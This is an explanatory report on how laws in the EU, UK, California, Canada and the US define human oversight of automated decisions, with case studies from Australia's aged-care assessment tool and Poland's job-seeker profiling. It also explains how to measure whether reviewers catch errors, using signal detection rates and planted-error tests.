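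The wording can be defended as a limit on what the provider has to guarantee. A provider can't see the workplaces of all its customers, so it would be unfair to hold it responsible for how often their staff over-rely on the software. It can explain the problem and design the screen sensibly, for instance by asking the recruiter for her own view before displaying the score. This defence doesn't apply to the deployer, which could measure over-reliance among its own staff.

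### Britain, California, Canada and US federal agencies

Other governments use similar language, but attach different consequences to it.

| Text | The person's role | Kind of duty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "Meaningful human involvement" | Ability, as the regulator reads it | Provisions on automated decisions in force since February 2026 |
| California's rules on automated decision technology | Interprets the output, reviews it with other information, has authority to change the decision | Ability | In force since January 2026, with compliance due from 1 January 2027 |
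| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Makes the final decision at the two highest impact levels | Presence | In force for federal institutions |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | "Human oversight, intervention, and accountability" | Ability, with testing of the system | Issued April 2025, with a year to comply |

The UK act replaced the country's version of Article 22. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may make most such decisions if they inform people and let them object, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The act requires anyone judging whether involvement is meaningful to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, but it doesn't define "meaningful" any further.

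The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, gave more detail in its guidance on AI, written under the earlier law. Under the guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated. Routine agreement is therefore a reason to ask questions, though it proves little on its own, as with the Dutch reoffending tool.

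California's rules are the most explicit about what the person overseeing a system has to do. They apply to technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions on matters such as jobs, housing, credit and health care. A business falls outside them if someone knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. An inspector could check all of this by watching a loan officer work for a morning. The rules do not require the business to show that the officer's analysis improves the decisions.

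The Canadian directive sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact. Software may decide without a person's direct involvement at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. An officer could meet that requirement by signing whatever appears on her screen, but the directive also imposes others, including training, testing before launch and monitoring of results.

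M-25-21, a memo from the White House's budget office, instructs federal agencies on their use of AI but is not a statute. For uses it calls high-impact, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its effects, monitor it, train its operators and provide human oversight. The required tests concern the AI's performance, so an agency could complete them without measuring whether its overseers catch errors.

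### When a person's presence takes a system outside the rules

Under several of these laws, human involvement affects whether the rules apply. This gives organisations a reason to describe their reviewers as influential, whether or not they are.

Under the GDPR, a decision with meaningful human involvement is not "solely" automated and falls outside Article 22, although the rest of the regulation still applies. California and the UK draw a similar line. Under Article 6(3) of the AI Act, a system used for one of the purposes in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision. Such a system might perform a narrow procedural task, tidy up work that a person has finished, or prepare material for a person to assess. The exemption probably covers a program that sorts applications into folders by language,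 but it never covers a system that profiles people, such as the employer's ranking software.

Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, describes draft European Commission guidelines on these classifications, which were open for consultation until 23 June 2026. Under the draft, a high-risk system stays in that class even with a person between it and the outcome, if that person can't in fact overturn its output. Bauer still described the guidelines as a draft in September 2026, so the final text may differ. He adds that a regulator can't easily observe whether someone is able to overturn an output. It can check that the organisation assigned and trained a person to oversee the system, but he considers this a poor proxy for that ability.

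There is a reasonable case for these exemptions. A tool that formats documents for an official doesn't need the same safeguards as one that refuses loans, and regulators have limited time. An exemption can also encourage good human oversight. If a bank faced the same duties with or without a capable loan officer, it would have less reason to pay for one.

The argument against the exemption is that the organisation usually judges its own reviewers. It claims the exemption because a reviewer has real influence, and it then no longer has the duties that might have revealed that the reviewer has none. A provider that relies on Article 6(3) must document its assessment but does not have to run an experiment. An applicant whose file a reviewer looks at for two minutes may also be worse off than one whose decision is openly automated, because she loses the specific right to have a human review the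 decision.

The US Department of Homeland Security faces a version of this dispute over how it classifies its AI tools. Under M-25-21, a use is high-impact if the output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that certain listed uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a particular tool is not. Some immigration enforcement tools produce leads or scores, and an officer then decides what to do. The argument for excluding such a tool is that the officer investigates further and acts on what she finds, so the output is only one input among several. The opposing argument is that the tool determines whom she investigates. If it selects 50 people out of 10,000, she may judge those 50 cases carefully, but she never considers whether someone else should have been selected, and a person selected by mistake still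 gets a visit.

The department could test part of the claim by hiding the scores from officers, as in the bank example. If the officers' choices barely change, the scores are probably not the principal basis for those choices. If the choices change a lot, it is hard to argue that the officers decide independently.

Canada avoids much of this problem because its directive covers systems that assist an officer as well as those that replace one. An officer's involvement can affect which safeguards an institution needs, but the directive still applies. This broader coverage means more paperwork for harmless tools. Exemptions like those in the EU would be easier to defend if an organisation had to show, with a test of this sort, that its reviewers sometimes disagree with the system and that their decisions then take effect.

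### The aged-care tool that assessors could not override

Since 1 November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) to decide how much government-funded care an older person receives at home. A trained assessor visits or phones the person and records details of their health, mobility and circumstances. One algorithm then assigns a funding classification, and another sets the person's priority. HelloCare (2025) reports that ongoing support has eight funding levels, and that the health department describes the tool as a rule-based process, not artificial intelligence.

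Under Australia's Aged Care Act, officials called assessment delegates formally approve access to services and decide on classification levels, according to an internal note in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). But they have to follow the methods set out in the Aged Care Rules, and in practice they rely on what the assessor recorded in the tool. Neither the delegate nor the assessor, however competent, can replace the tool's result.

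Assessors had expected to be able to override the tool's results. According to HelloCare, a May 2025 guide for assessors allowed them to accept or adjust those results. But *What are human assessors good for*, in The Medical Republic, reports that a Senate hearing was told the decision to remove the override came in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, which the government delivered in May 2024. If both accounts are right, the guide still included the override about a year after the decision to remove it.

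The legal basis for the ban was also unclear to some of those responsible for scrutinising it. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) said that a user guide told assessors they could not override the classification, citing a rule that doesn't mention overrides. Scarr sat on the Senate committee that had examined the rules, and he said nobody had suggested to it that overrides would be banned. The Commonwealth Ombudsman later concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions. Both accounts can be true, because a rule that prescribes a calculation allows no other answer, even if it never mentions overrides.

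Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, defended the arrangement in parliament. *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm* (Egan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" because it relies on what assessors document first. The department adds that funding is limited and that a standard method allocates it consistently. This is a serious argument, because if overrides depended on the assessor, two people with the same needs could get different amounts of care, and the one with the more persuasive family might get more.

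But assessors do not oversee an algorithm's output merely by supplying its input. An assessor who thinks the result is wrong can correct a mistaken answer, but if every answer is accurate, she has no honest way to change the result. She may then be tempted to exaggerate someone's difficulties until the algorithm produces the level she thinks is right. If enough assessors did so, the records would no longer describe people's needs accurately, and nobody could use them to test the algorithm.

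Requests for internal review rose sharply. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July 2026 that the department had received 834 since November. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, gives 989, against 170 in the whole of 2024–25 under the old system. The department had finalised 606 of the 989 by early June:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
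| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained in the published breakdown | 65 |

Reviewers affirmed or changed the decision in 224 requests, and changed it in 59 per cent of them. This percentage is not the tool's error rate, because people who ask for a review are more likely than others to have a bad result. Publicity about the tool could partly explain the rise in requests, but frail people may not have the energy to complain about a wrong decision. Measuring the error rate would require a random sample of assessments, with clinicians working out each classification independently.

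The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published his investigation on 26 October 2026 and found that the department had administered the system unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that he called the tool a "technological black box" unless the department explained it better. The department had also failed to comply with two recommendations of the Robodebt Royal Commission, one on explanations, review and publishing the rules, and the other on a body to audit automated decisions. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports his view that the department had set up a legal framework without understanding important parts of it, and perhaps still did not understand them.

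The investigation did not test whether the results were clinically correct or measure how many people received incorrect ones. One complaint in the report, described by Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), came from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease who faced a wait of ten to eleven months. Her case suggests a possible fault but does not show how common it is. According to Liao, the government had already created a separate priority route in June for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases.

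The department defended its testing by citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the classification algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that these trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Liao cites evidence given to the Senate that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its introduction. These statements are compatible if the trials covered the questions but not the final method of turning answers into funding, which needs separate testing.

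In the EU, a comparable decision would probably count as solely automated, because under the 2018 guidelines an assessor who cannot change the outcome is not meaningfully involved. A national law could still authorise the decision with suitable safeguards. The AI Act might offer less protection, since it is not meant to cover software that only executes rules written by people, which is how the department describes the IAT.

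On 2 July 2026, the Australian Senate passed a bill to restore the override. The Greens, the Coalition and Senator David Pocock co-sponsored it, according to the Australian Greens' *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate* (2026). The bill would require the IAT to "support, not replace" assessors' professional judgement, and would let people assessed since November 2025 ask for a new assessment if they believed the algorithm was wrong. The governing Labor Party opposed the bill, but Rae promised an alternative form of human oversight for disputed results (Egan, 2026, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*).

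The bill would require that assessors be able to override the tool, and its effect on older people would depend on how assessors used that power. Suppose clinicians find that the tool misclassifies 60 of 300 people. If assessors correct 45 of those errors but wrongly change 25 of the other 240 results, the number of errors falls from 60 to 40. If they correct 30 and wrongly change 50, it rises to 80. Australia could collect these figures before settling the law by letting assessors record the classification they would have chosen and comparing it with the clinicians'.

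The government has so far preferred a narrower remedy. It noted the Ombudsman's recommendation to let delegates substitute their own decision, and pointed to an escalation process for complex cases. It expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms to report in the first half of that year. The bill had not passed the lower house when iTnews reported on it in July. In an interim report, a Senate committee has urged the government to change the law so that clinicians can override the algorithms, according to Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

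## Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

A reviewer who can change outputs helps only if she changes the ones that are wrong. Each review has four possible results: she changes a wrong output, accepts a wrong output, changes a correct one or accepts a correct one. An office has to estimate how often each result occurs to know whether its reviewers reduce errors.

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that reviewers change, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they change. The override rate is the share of all outputs that they change, and the office can calculate it from the software's records alone. To calculate the other two, the office has to know which outputs were wrong, for instance because it planted the errors itself.

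### Ability and threshold

Psychologists use both rates in signal detection theory, a framework for decisions based on noisy evidence, such as judging whether a faint stimulus was present (Wixted, 2026, *Signal Detection Theory*). Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. They separate a reviewer's sensitivity, or how well she can detect errors, from her response bias, or her tendency to report an error given the evidence she perceives. Response bias is easier to picture as a threshold, the amount of suspicion a reviewer needs before she steps in.

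At the invented benefits office, a reviewer with high sensitivity usually finds wrong payments more suspicious than correct ones. If she lowers her threshold for changing a payment, she changes more wrong payments but also more correct ones. To catch more errors without more false alarms, she needs higher sensitivity, which she might get from seeing all three months of earnings instead of only the total.

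The usual measure of sensitivity is called d′ ("d-prime"):

**d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes 1 and 16 per cent becomes −1. A reviewer who changes 84 per cent of wrong outputs and 16 per cent of right ones has a d′ of 2. So does one who changes 50 per cent of wrong outputs and 2.3 per cent of right ones. They are equally good at telling wrong from right, but the second needs more evidence before she acts. If a reviewer's two rates are equal, her d′ is zero, however many outputs she changes. (The formula assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong outputs, which is only roughly true of real people.)

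The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Better information or training may raise a reviewer's sensitivity, but if she recognises errors and is afraid to correct them, the office has to address the cause of her fear.

### Two teams with the same override rate

Suppose two teams at the benefits office each review 10,000 decisions, of which 500 are wrong. Each team overrides 5 per cent of its decisions, or 500. Team A looks for errors, and Team B picks decisions to override at random. For now, assume that overriding a wrong decision always makes it right, and overriding a right one always makes it wrong.

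| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs changed | 450 | 25 |
| Right outputs changed | 50 | 475 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Detection rate | 90% | 5% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions left | 100 | 950 |

Without review, 500 decisions would be wrong. Team A cuts that number to 100, while Team B nearly doubles it. A manager who knew that the system was wrong 5 per cent of the time might find Team B's override rate reassuring because it is also 5 per cent.

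Checking a sample of overrides would expose Team B's poor decisions, since only 5 per cent of its changes were justified, compared with 90 per cent of Team A's. But if a team changed 25 wrong payments and no right ones, every override would be justified even though the team missed 95 per cent of the errors. To find the missed errors, someone has to check the payments the team accepted.

### When review reduces errors

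Reviewers correct some wrong outputs and spoil some right ones. The number they correct is the detection rate times the number of wrong outputs, and the number they spoil is the false-alarm rate times the number of right outputs. Dividing both by the total number of outputs gives the condition for review to leave fewer errors than it found:

**detection rate × share wrong > false-alarm rate × share right**

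When 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, there are 19 correct outputs for every wrong one. The detection rate therefore has to be more than 19 times the false-alarm rate for a flagged output to be more likely wrong than right. For both Team A and Team B, it is 171 times the false-alarm rate.

The condition is a little stricter if reviewers sometimes replace one wrong amount with another, for example by changing a payment from 400 to 450 when the claimant should receive 500. If only 80 per cent of their changes to wrong payments produce the right amount, the ratio has to exceed 23.75 instead of 19. This problem doesn't arise when a decision has only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing a claim.

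The condition also treats all errors as equally bad, but an office may have good reason to weight them differently. Suppose its reviewers check only refusals, 5 per cent of which are wrong, and it considers wrongly refusing a benefit ten times as harmful as wrongly paying one. Review then reduces total harm if the detection rate is more than 1.9 times the false-alarm rate.

The threshold can determine whether a reviewer meets the condition. The table below shows results for one reviewer with a d′ of 2 who checks the office's 10,000 decisions at four thresholds, with all errors counted equally.

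| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84% | 16% | About 1,590 |
| Medium | 50% | 2.3% | About 470 |
| High | 32% | 0.7% | About 405 |
| Very high | 16% | 0.1% | About 430 |

The reviewer leaves the fewest errors when she catches only about a third of them. If the office set her a target for the detection rate alone, she could meet it by lowering her threshold, but wrong decisions would triple from the 500 the office had without her. Gaube and colleagues similarly distinguish error detection from a more demanding form of oversight, in which people intervene on wrong outputs and rely on the system when it works well.

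### Why a better system is harder to review

Suppose the provider improves the software until only 50 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, and Team A keeps the same detection and false-alarm rates. The team corrects 45 of the 50 errors but also wrongly changes about 52 of the 9,950 correct decisions, leaving about 57 errors. Its review removed four fifths of the errors in the old system but slightly increases the number in the new one. At this error rate, review reduces errors only if the detection rate is more than 199 times the false-alarm rate.

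Team A could respond by raising its threshold, but would then catch fewer errors. The reviewer with a d′ of 2 does best by catching 32 per cent of errors in the old system, where 5 per cent of outputs are wrong, and about 5 per cent of errors in the new one, where 0.5 per cent are wrong. Her ability is the same in both, but wrong payments are so rare in the new system that even a fairly suspicious payment is probably right. At these detection rates, her review reduces the number of errors by about 95 in the old system but only about one in the new one.

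That calculation optimistically assumes that her ability doesn't decline. If she checks 40 decisions a day and 0.5 per cent are wrong, she meets one error every five days on average, so she gets little practice and may stop expecting to find any. Sterz and colleagues also note the irony that institutions often buy a system because it is supposed to decide better than human experts, then assign the same experts to oversee it. Methods for helping them, such as training and showing how confident the system is, have had inconsistent effects.

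A reviewer may also fail to notice when a good system gets worse. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyses an experiment in which 60 people used an aid that started out 75 or 90 per cent reliable and could then lose 5 or 10 per cent of its reliability without any alert. With the better aid, a user would expect about two errors in 20 cases before a 5 per cent loss and three after it. Chance alone often produces a difference of that size, so one person's experience is a poor test of whether an update has damaged the software.

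People should still check accurate systems, since the remaining errors may be serious, but they should be selective about what they check. Suppose 2,000 of the office's 10,000 claimants have uneven earnings, and 400 of the 500 wrong payments are among them. In that group 20 per cent of payments are wrong, so a detection rate more than four times the false-alarm rate is enough. Among the other 8,000 claimants, the detection rate would have to be more than 79 times the false-alarm rate. The office could have reviewers check every claim with uneven earnings and only a sample of the rest.

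### Poland's job-seeker profiles

An override rate is more informative if the office also has an estimate of how often the system is wrong. Reviewers can't correct more errors than the number of outputs they change, so their detection rate can be no higher than the override rate divided by the share of outputs that are wrong. This limit can be low when reviewers change very few outputs.

Poland's system for sorting job seekers used 24 pieces of information about each person. Eight came from registration and the rest from an interview in which staff matched the person's answers to fixed lists, including one of 22 possible obstacles to finding work. The system put about two thirds of people in the second category, which received the most resources. It put around 30 per cent in the third, for people with serious difficulties, and job centres had little to offer them in practice.

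Early statistics suggested that staff at Polish job centres overrode the system that profiled unemployed people in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. At that rate, staff corrected at most a fifth of the errors if 5 per cent of the system's categories were wrong, and at most a twentieth if 20 per cent were wrong. So few overrides would have been reasonable only if the system was almost always right, and the people using it did not seem to think it was. In an official evaluation, 44 per cent of local job centres called the profiling useless in their daily work and 80 per cent wanted the system changed.

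Heavy workloads at the job centres and managers who discouraged overrides explain much of the low override rate. AlgorithmWatch reports that staff also feared trouble from supervisors if someone later questioned an override. In signal detection terms, too little time lowers staff's sensitivity to errors, and fear of supervisors raises their threshold for overriding. Training might have helped staff recognise a wrong category, but it would not have made it safer for them to change it.

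The software also made it harder to override a result. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, reports that it logged every override and required a typed justification. Accepting the result was easier, so advisers had a reason to do so even when they doubted it. The paper also found that the profiling deprived job seekers of a right of appeal, which removed another way to discover errors.

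The 1 per cent figure may still understate how often staff resisted the system. *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) shows, from interviews, documents and statistics, that some staff worked around the algorithm without openly correcting it. For example, an adviser who knew the scoring could choose a different obstacle from the list of 22 to get the category she wanted, and the log would record no override. The job seeker may get better help, but the records become unreliable, as they would if Australia's aged-care assessors exaggerated people's needs.

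*How Context Matters*, a later study of the same Polish system, argues that research on oversight has focused on people's cognitive limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies policy, the organisation, professionalism and technology as influences on how caseworkers oversee a system. If reviewers catch few of the errors, an office should therefore check their workloads and their managers' instructions before concluding that they are inattentive.

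### What experiments show about automation bias

Automation bias makes reviewers catch fewer of the machine's errors, so an experimenter has to look for it in cases where the machine is wrong. Frequent agreement with the machine is weak evidence of bias, as with the Dutch reoffending tool. The EDPS nevertheless describes the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which police in Durham, England, began using in 2017, as a classic case of automation bias because officers frequently followed its risk categories.

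EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes a study, published in *Radiology* in 2023, in which 27 radiologists evaluated 50 mammograms while an AI system suggested a category for each image on a standard reporting scale. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among both inexperienced and experienced radiologists, so expertise alone doesn't protect a reviewer from automation bias.

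An earlier online experiment by Biermann and colleagues, cited by Walter (2023), also found that participants could neither identify nor improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations. Walter concludes that institutions should rely on human monitors only where they have proof that the monitors prevent harm in that particular case. This standard is demanding, but it allows for cases where people do well, and Sterz and colleagues cite examples of operators who identified a system's errors.

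The largest of these experiments, in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied hiring and lending decisions, suggests that people do not simply defer to machines. The full report is *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, gives the details of the same experiment.

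The applicants were 528 people in Italy and Germany, who first did two tasks. In one, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. In the other, they received a loan that tripled in value and chose how much to return. The researchers then trained AI models to predict the results. The "fair" versions used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" versions also used gender and nationality. The generic versions strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

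Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third saw the fair version's grades and a third saw the generic version's. The researchers told those who saw grades which version they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals earned more if an applicant they had chosen did well at the sums or returned more of the loan.

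Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they did not follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always taking the AI's advice.

Still, the advice affected whom the professionals chose. Without an AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

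Gaudeul and colleagues interpret this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Two summaries from the Commission's policy lab are both accurate but give different impressions. EU Policy Lab (2024) says that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) says they were as likely to follow an AI programmed for fairness as one that was not. A reader of the second might think that the professionals deferred to the AI.

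The professionals resembled Team B more than a team that approves everything. They often rejected the advice, but no more often when it was discriminatory, so their readiness to disagree did not prevent discrimination. The experiment can't provide a detection rate because the researchers did not mark individual recommendations as right or wrong. The tasks were also artificial. In interviews with 13 of the professionals, participants complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and asked for more guidance on when to override it. An employer could provide both the feedback and the guidance.

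Reviewing AI-generated text is a different task, because one document can contain many separate errors. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports two online experiments on a related problem, in which participants checked information that an AI system had extracted. The researchers used signal detection theory to study how the presentation of information affects people's ability to detect errors.

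Under Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals, a reviewer would check a language model's summary of a hearing. If the summary gives the wrong date for a dismissal, she can find the error by looking up that date in the transcript. If it leaves out a witness who supported the claimant, she has no particular statement to look up and must read the whole transcript, which the summary was supposed to spare her. The agency should therefore measure detection separately for each kind of error. If a reviewer catches 40 of 50 wrong facts and 5 of 50 omissions, her overall detection rate of 45 per cent doesn't show that she catches most wrong facts but misses most omissions.

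### Time, agreement and written reasons

Measuring how many errors reviewers catch takes work, so institutions often look at signs of careful review instead, such as the time spent on each case. A very short time can show that a proper review did not happen. If working out a payment from three months of earnings takes at least two minutes, a reviewer who approves it in 15 seconds hasn't done the calculation. But a case that stays open for ten minutes proves little, since she may have been on the telephone, waiting for a screen to load, or checking the wrong month.

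Comparing reviewers' results can also reveal a problem more easily than rule one out. Suppose two reviewers independently check the same 1,000 payments and reach different results on 80. Each payment has one correct amount, so at least one reviewer is wrong in each of those 80 cases, and their average error rate is at least 4 per cent. But if they agree on all 1,000, they may both be right, or they may both be approving whatever the system proposes.

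Written reasons are better evidence if they include details that another person can check. "Earnings of 300, 300 and 600, average 400, payment should be 500" shows that the reviewer used the right figures and the right rule. "Reviewed, no concerns" shows no more than a ticked box. A reviewer can also accept the output without much thought and then write a convincing reason, or might have a language model write it.

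The office also has to consider when to ask reviewers for reasons. If a reviewer must justify only overrides, as in Poland, overriding takes more effort than accepting, and her threshold for overriding rises. Asking for reasons on a random sample of accepted outputs too would reduce that difference in effort and give the office some evidence about the cases where reviewers may have missed errors.

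### Unfairness that no single case reveals

Some errors are invisible to even the most capable reviewer if she sees only one case at a time. Suppose a bank's lending software assesses 1,000 men and 1,000 women with equally borderline finances, and accepts 550 of the men and 450 of the women. A careful loan officer could reasonably have refused any one of the rejected applicants, so checking the refusals one by one would not reveal that the software favours men.

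A reviewer who handles 20 of the men and 20 of the women would, on average, see the system accept 11 men and 9 women. Software that gave every applicant a 50 per cent chance would accept at least two more men than women in about a third of such batches. Across all 2,000 applicants, it would accept at least 100 more men than women less than once in 100,000 times. The full records are therefore overwhelming evidence that the system treats men and women differently, but a reviewer who sees only one batch has almost no evidence of it.

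The reviewer also could not correct the problem by overriding decisions. About 50 more of the women would have got a loan with equal treatment, but the files don't show which ones, so someone has to change the model. For this reason, Gaube and colleagues make monitoring fairness between groups part of longer-term oversight, which uses data from days or weeks of decisions.

Langer and colleagues include unfair outputs among the errors that overseers should detect, but say that anyone measuring whether they do so has to choose a standard of fairness first. The choice matters because a model can be equally well calibrated for two groups and still wrongly give a high score to more people in one of them. If a bank tells its reviewers to "watch for unfair decisions" without choosing a standard, it can't calculate how many they missed.

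*Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) proposes software that monitors fairness and alerts a reviewer to individual outputs that may need a closer look. It suggests that with experience the reviewer might learn to predict where the system will be unfair. A simple check of this kind would rerun a woman's application with only her gender changed and warn the reviewer if the result changed too. It would not detect a model that ignores gender but uses something closely related to it, such as a history of part-time work. The alerts may improve reviewers' decisions, but this would need to be measured.

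Poland's Supreme Audit Office, which oversees public spending, looked at the system as a whole and found that the scoring rules assessed women differently from men, and that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be put in the third category. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights organisation, had to use freedom of information law, and in one dispute go to court, to get the questions and scoring rules published. An adviser interviewing one single mother could have known that her category was unhelpful without knowing that the rules tended to put single mothers in it.

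Reviewers' own biases are just as hard to see in individual cases. Each professional in the Joint Research Centre's experiment made 12 choices, and the researchers found the discrimination by pooling nearly 17,000 choices. For the same reason, Gaudeul and colleagues suggest examining decisions to override. If loan officers reverse 12 per cent of refusals for German applicants and 6 per cent for Italian applicants with the same scores, the bank should investigate, even if the officers gave a plausible reason for every reversal.

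## Testing oversight with planted errors and drills

An office can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by having experienced officers decide the cases again afterwards, or by planting known errors in the cases the reviewers check.

### From a checklist to an experiment

Langer and colleagues describe compliance tests that range from checking that a reviewer has a stop button to creating a situation in which she should press it and watching what she does.

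Checklists are good at finding things that are missing. If a system has no stop button, an inspector doesn't need an experiment to prove that nobody can press one. But Langer and colleagues point out that nobody can write a complete checklist, because there is always another possible requirement, such as a particular skill or a maximum shift length.

An organisation can also use an experiment to compare two designs, such as a screen that shows all three months of earnings and one that shows only the total. Experiments cost money, and a single one may settle little, because reliable conclusions often take several studies. A small office can't run several studies after every software update, but it can plant errors among its own reviewers' cases. Although this is a modest experiment, it uses the people, software and workload that the office wants to know about.

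### Planting the errors

The test team starts with errors that have happened before, which it can find in appeals, complaints and records of past repairs. At the invented benefits office, the team might plant a payment based on the latest month's earnings, a wage an employer reported twice, and a letter that leaves out a fact in the claimant's favour. Each case should contain only one error, so the team knows which error a reviewer missed.

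Next, two officers separately use the Act to work out the right answer to each case. If they disagree, the team drops the case, because it couldn't fairly count a reviewer's answer as wrong. Where the law leaves the decision to an official, the team can plant only errors that no careful official would defend, such as a refusal that ignores a medical certificate in the file.

The claimants should be fictional, but their files have to look real. A file without the usual stray letters and spelling mistakes could reveal the test. The team also needs fictional cases with correct outputs, because otherwise a reviewer who changed every file that looked odd would get a perfect score.

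The office tells its reviewers that it plants cases from time to time, but not when or which ones. It assigns them at random across reviewers, days and hours. For each case, it records whether the reviewer changed the output, what she changed it to, and how long she took. If the right answer is 500 and she changes 400 to 450, the office records this separately, because she noticed a problem but didn't fix it. The time matters because finding an error after the payment has gone out is too late to prevent the harm.

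The team then has to remove the cases before they affect anyone. A marker that reviewers can't see should stop each case before it reaches the payment system, the post room, the office's statistics or the data for retraining a model. The team should test this with a single case before it plants 60, and then check that every planted case has been removed. Reviewers may also want to telephone a claimant or an employer about a suspicious file, so someone on the team has to answer those calls.

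Finally, the team shows each reviewer what she caught and missed, and asks how she checked the cases. One reviewer may not have known that the law uses a three-month average. Another may have known but skipped the earnings screen because it takes a minute to load. Their scores could be the same, but only the first needs training.

### What 60 planted errors can show

Suppose the reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors. Their detection rate is 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 68 to 88 per cent. The office therefore can't tell whether they miss one error in three or one in eight.

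Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If reviewers miss 5 per cent of errors in the long run, the probability that they catch 60 in a row is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6 per cent. That is just unlikely enough, by the usual 5 per cent standard, for the office to rule out a miss rate of 5 per cent or more. It can't rule out 3 or 4 per cent. There is a convenient approximation:

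**highest plausible miss rate = 3 / number of planted errors, if reviewers missed none**

To show that the miss rate is under 1 per cent, the office would need about 300 planted errors with no misses. If reviewers missed one, it would need about 475.

Measuring improvement also takes many cases. Suppose a training course raises the detection rate from 70 to 80 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, the office would have to plant about 290 errors before the course and 290 after. If it planted only 60 each time, it could easily conclude that a useful course had failed.

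The overall rate can also hide large differences between people. If three reviewers are each given 20 of the 60 errors, and two catch all 20 while the third catches 8, the total is again 48, but the third reviewer clearly has a problem. If each catches 16, the interval for any one of them is about 58 to 92 per cent, which is far too wide for a manager to rank them or decide who gets a bonus.

The result also depends on the mix of errors. Suppose 40 of the planted errors are duplicated wages, of which reviewers catch 39, and 20 are omissions from letters, of which they catch 9. The total caught is again 48. If four fifths of the office's real errors are omissions, its reviewers probably catch only about 56 per cent of real errors (one fifth of 97.5 per cent plus four fifths of 45 per cent). To find the real mix, the office has to recheck a random sample of ordinary decisions.

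### Fictional weapons and covert tests at airports

Airport security has tested its staff in this way for decades. Very few passengers carry weapons in their bags, so the screeners who examine X-ray images get little practice at finding them. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, software that adds a recorded image of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The screener then learns whether she caught it. EDPS suggests using this method to keep people attentive when they oversee automated decisions, since errors there can also be rare.

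*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of the projected threat images. Earlier studies had found rates of about 80 to 90 per cent. Many airports use these scores to assess individual screeners. Under EU rules, a screener whose score is too low may have to retrain and pass an image test before going back to work.

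The researchers also asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the projected images. After correcting for the extra missed images in the sample, they found that 34 per cent had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. In some, the weapon seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. In others, a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. These problems affected 65 per cent of images with loose items in a tray, but only 8 per cent of those with a bag.

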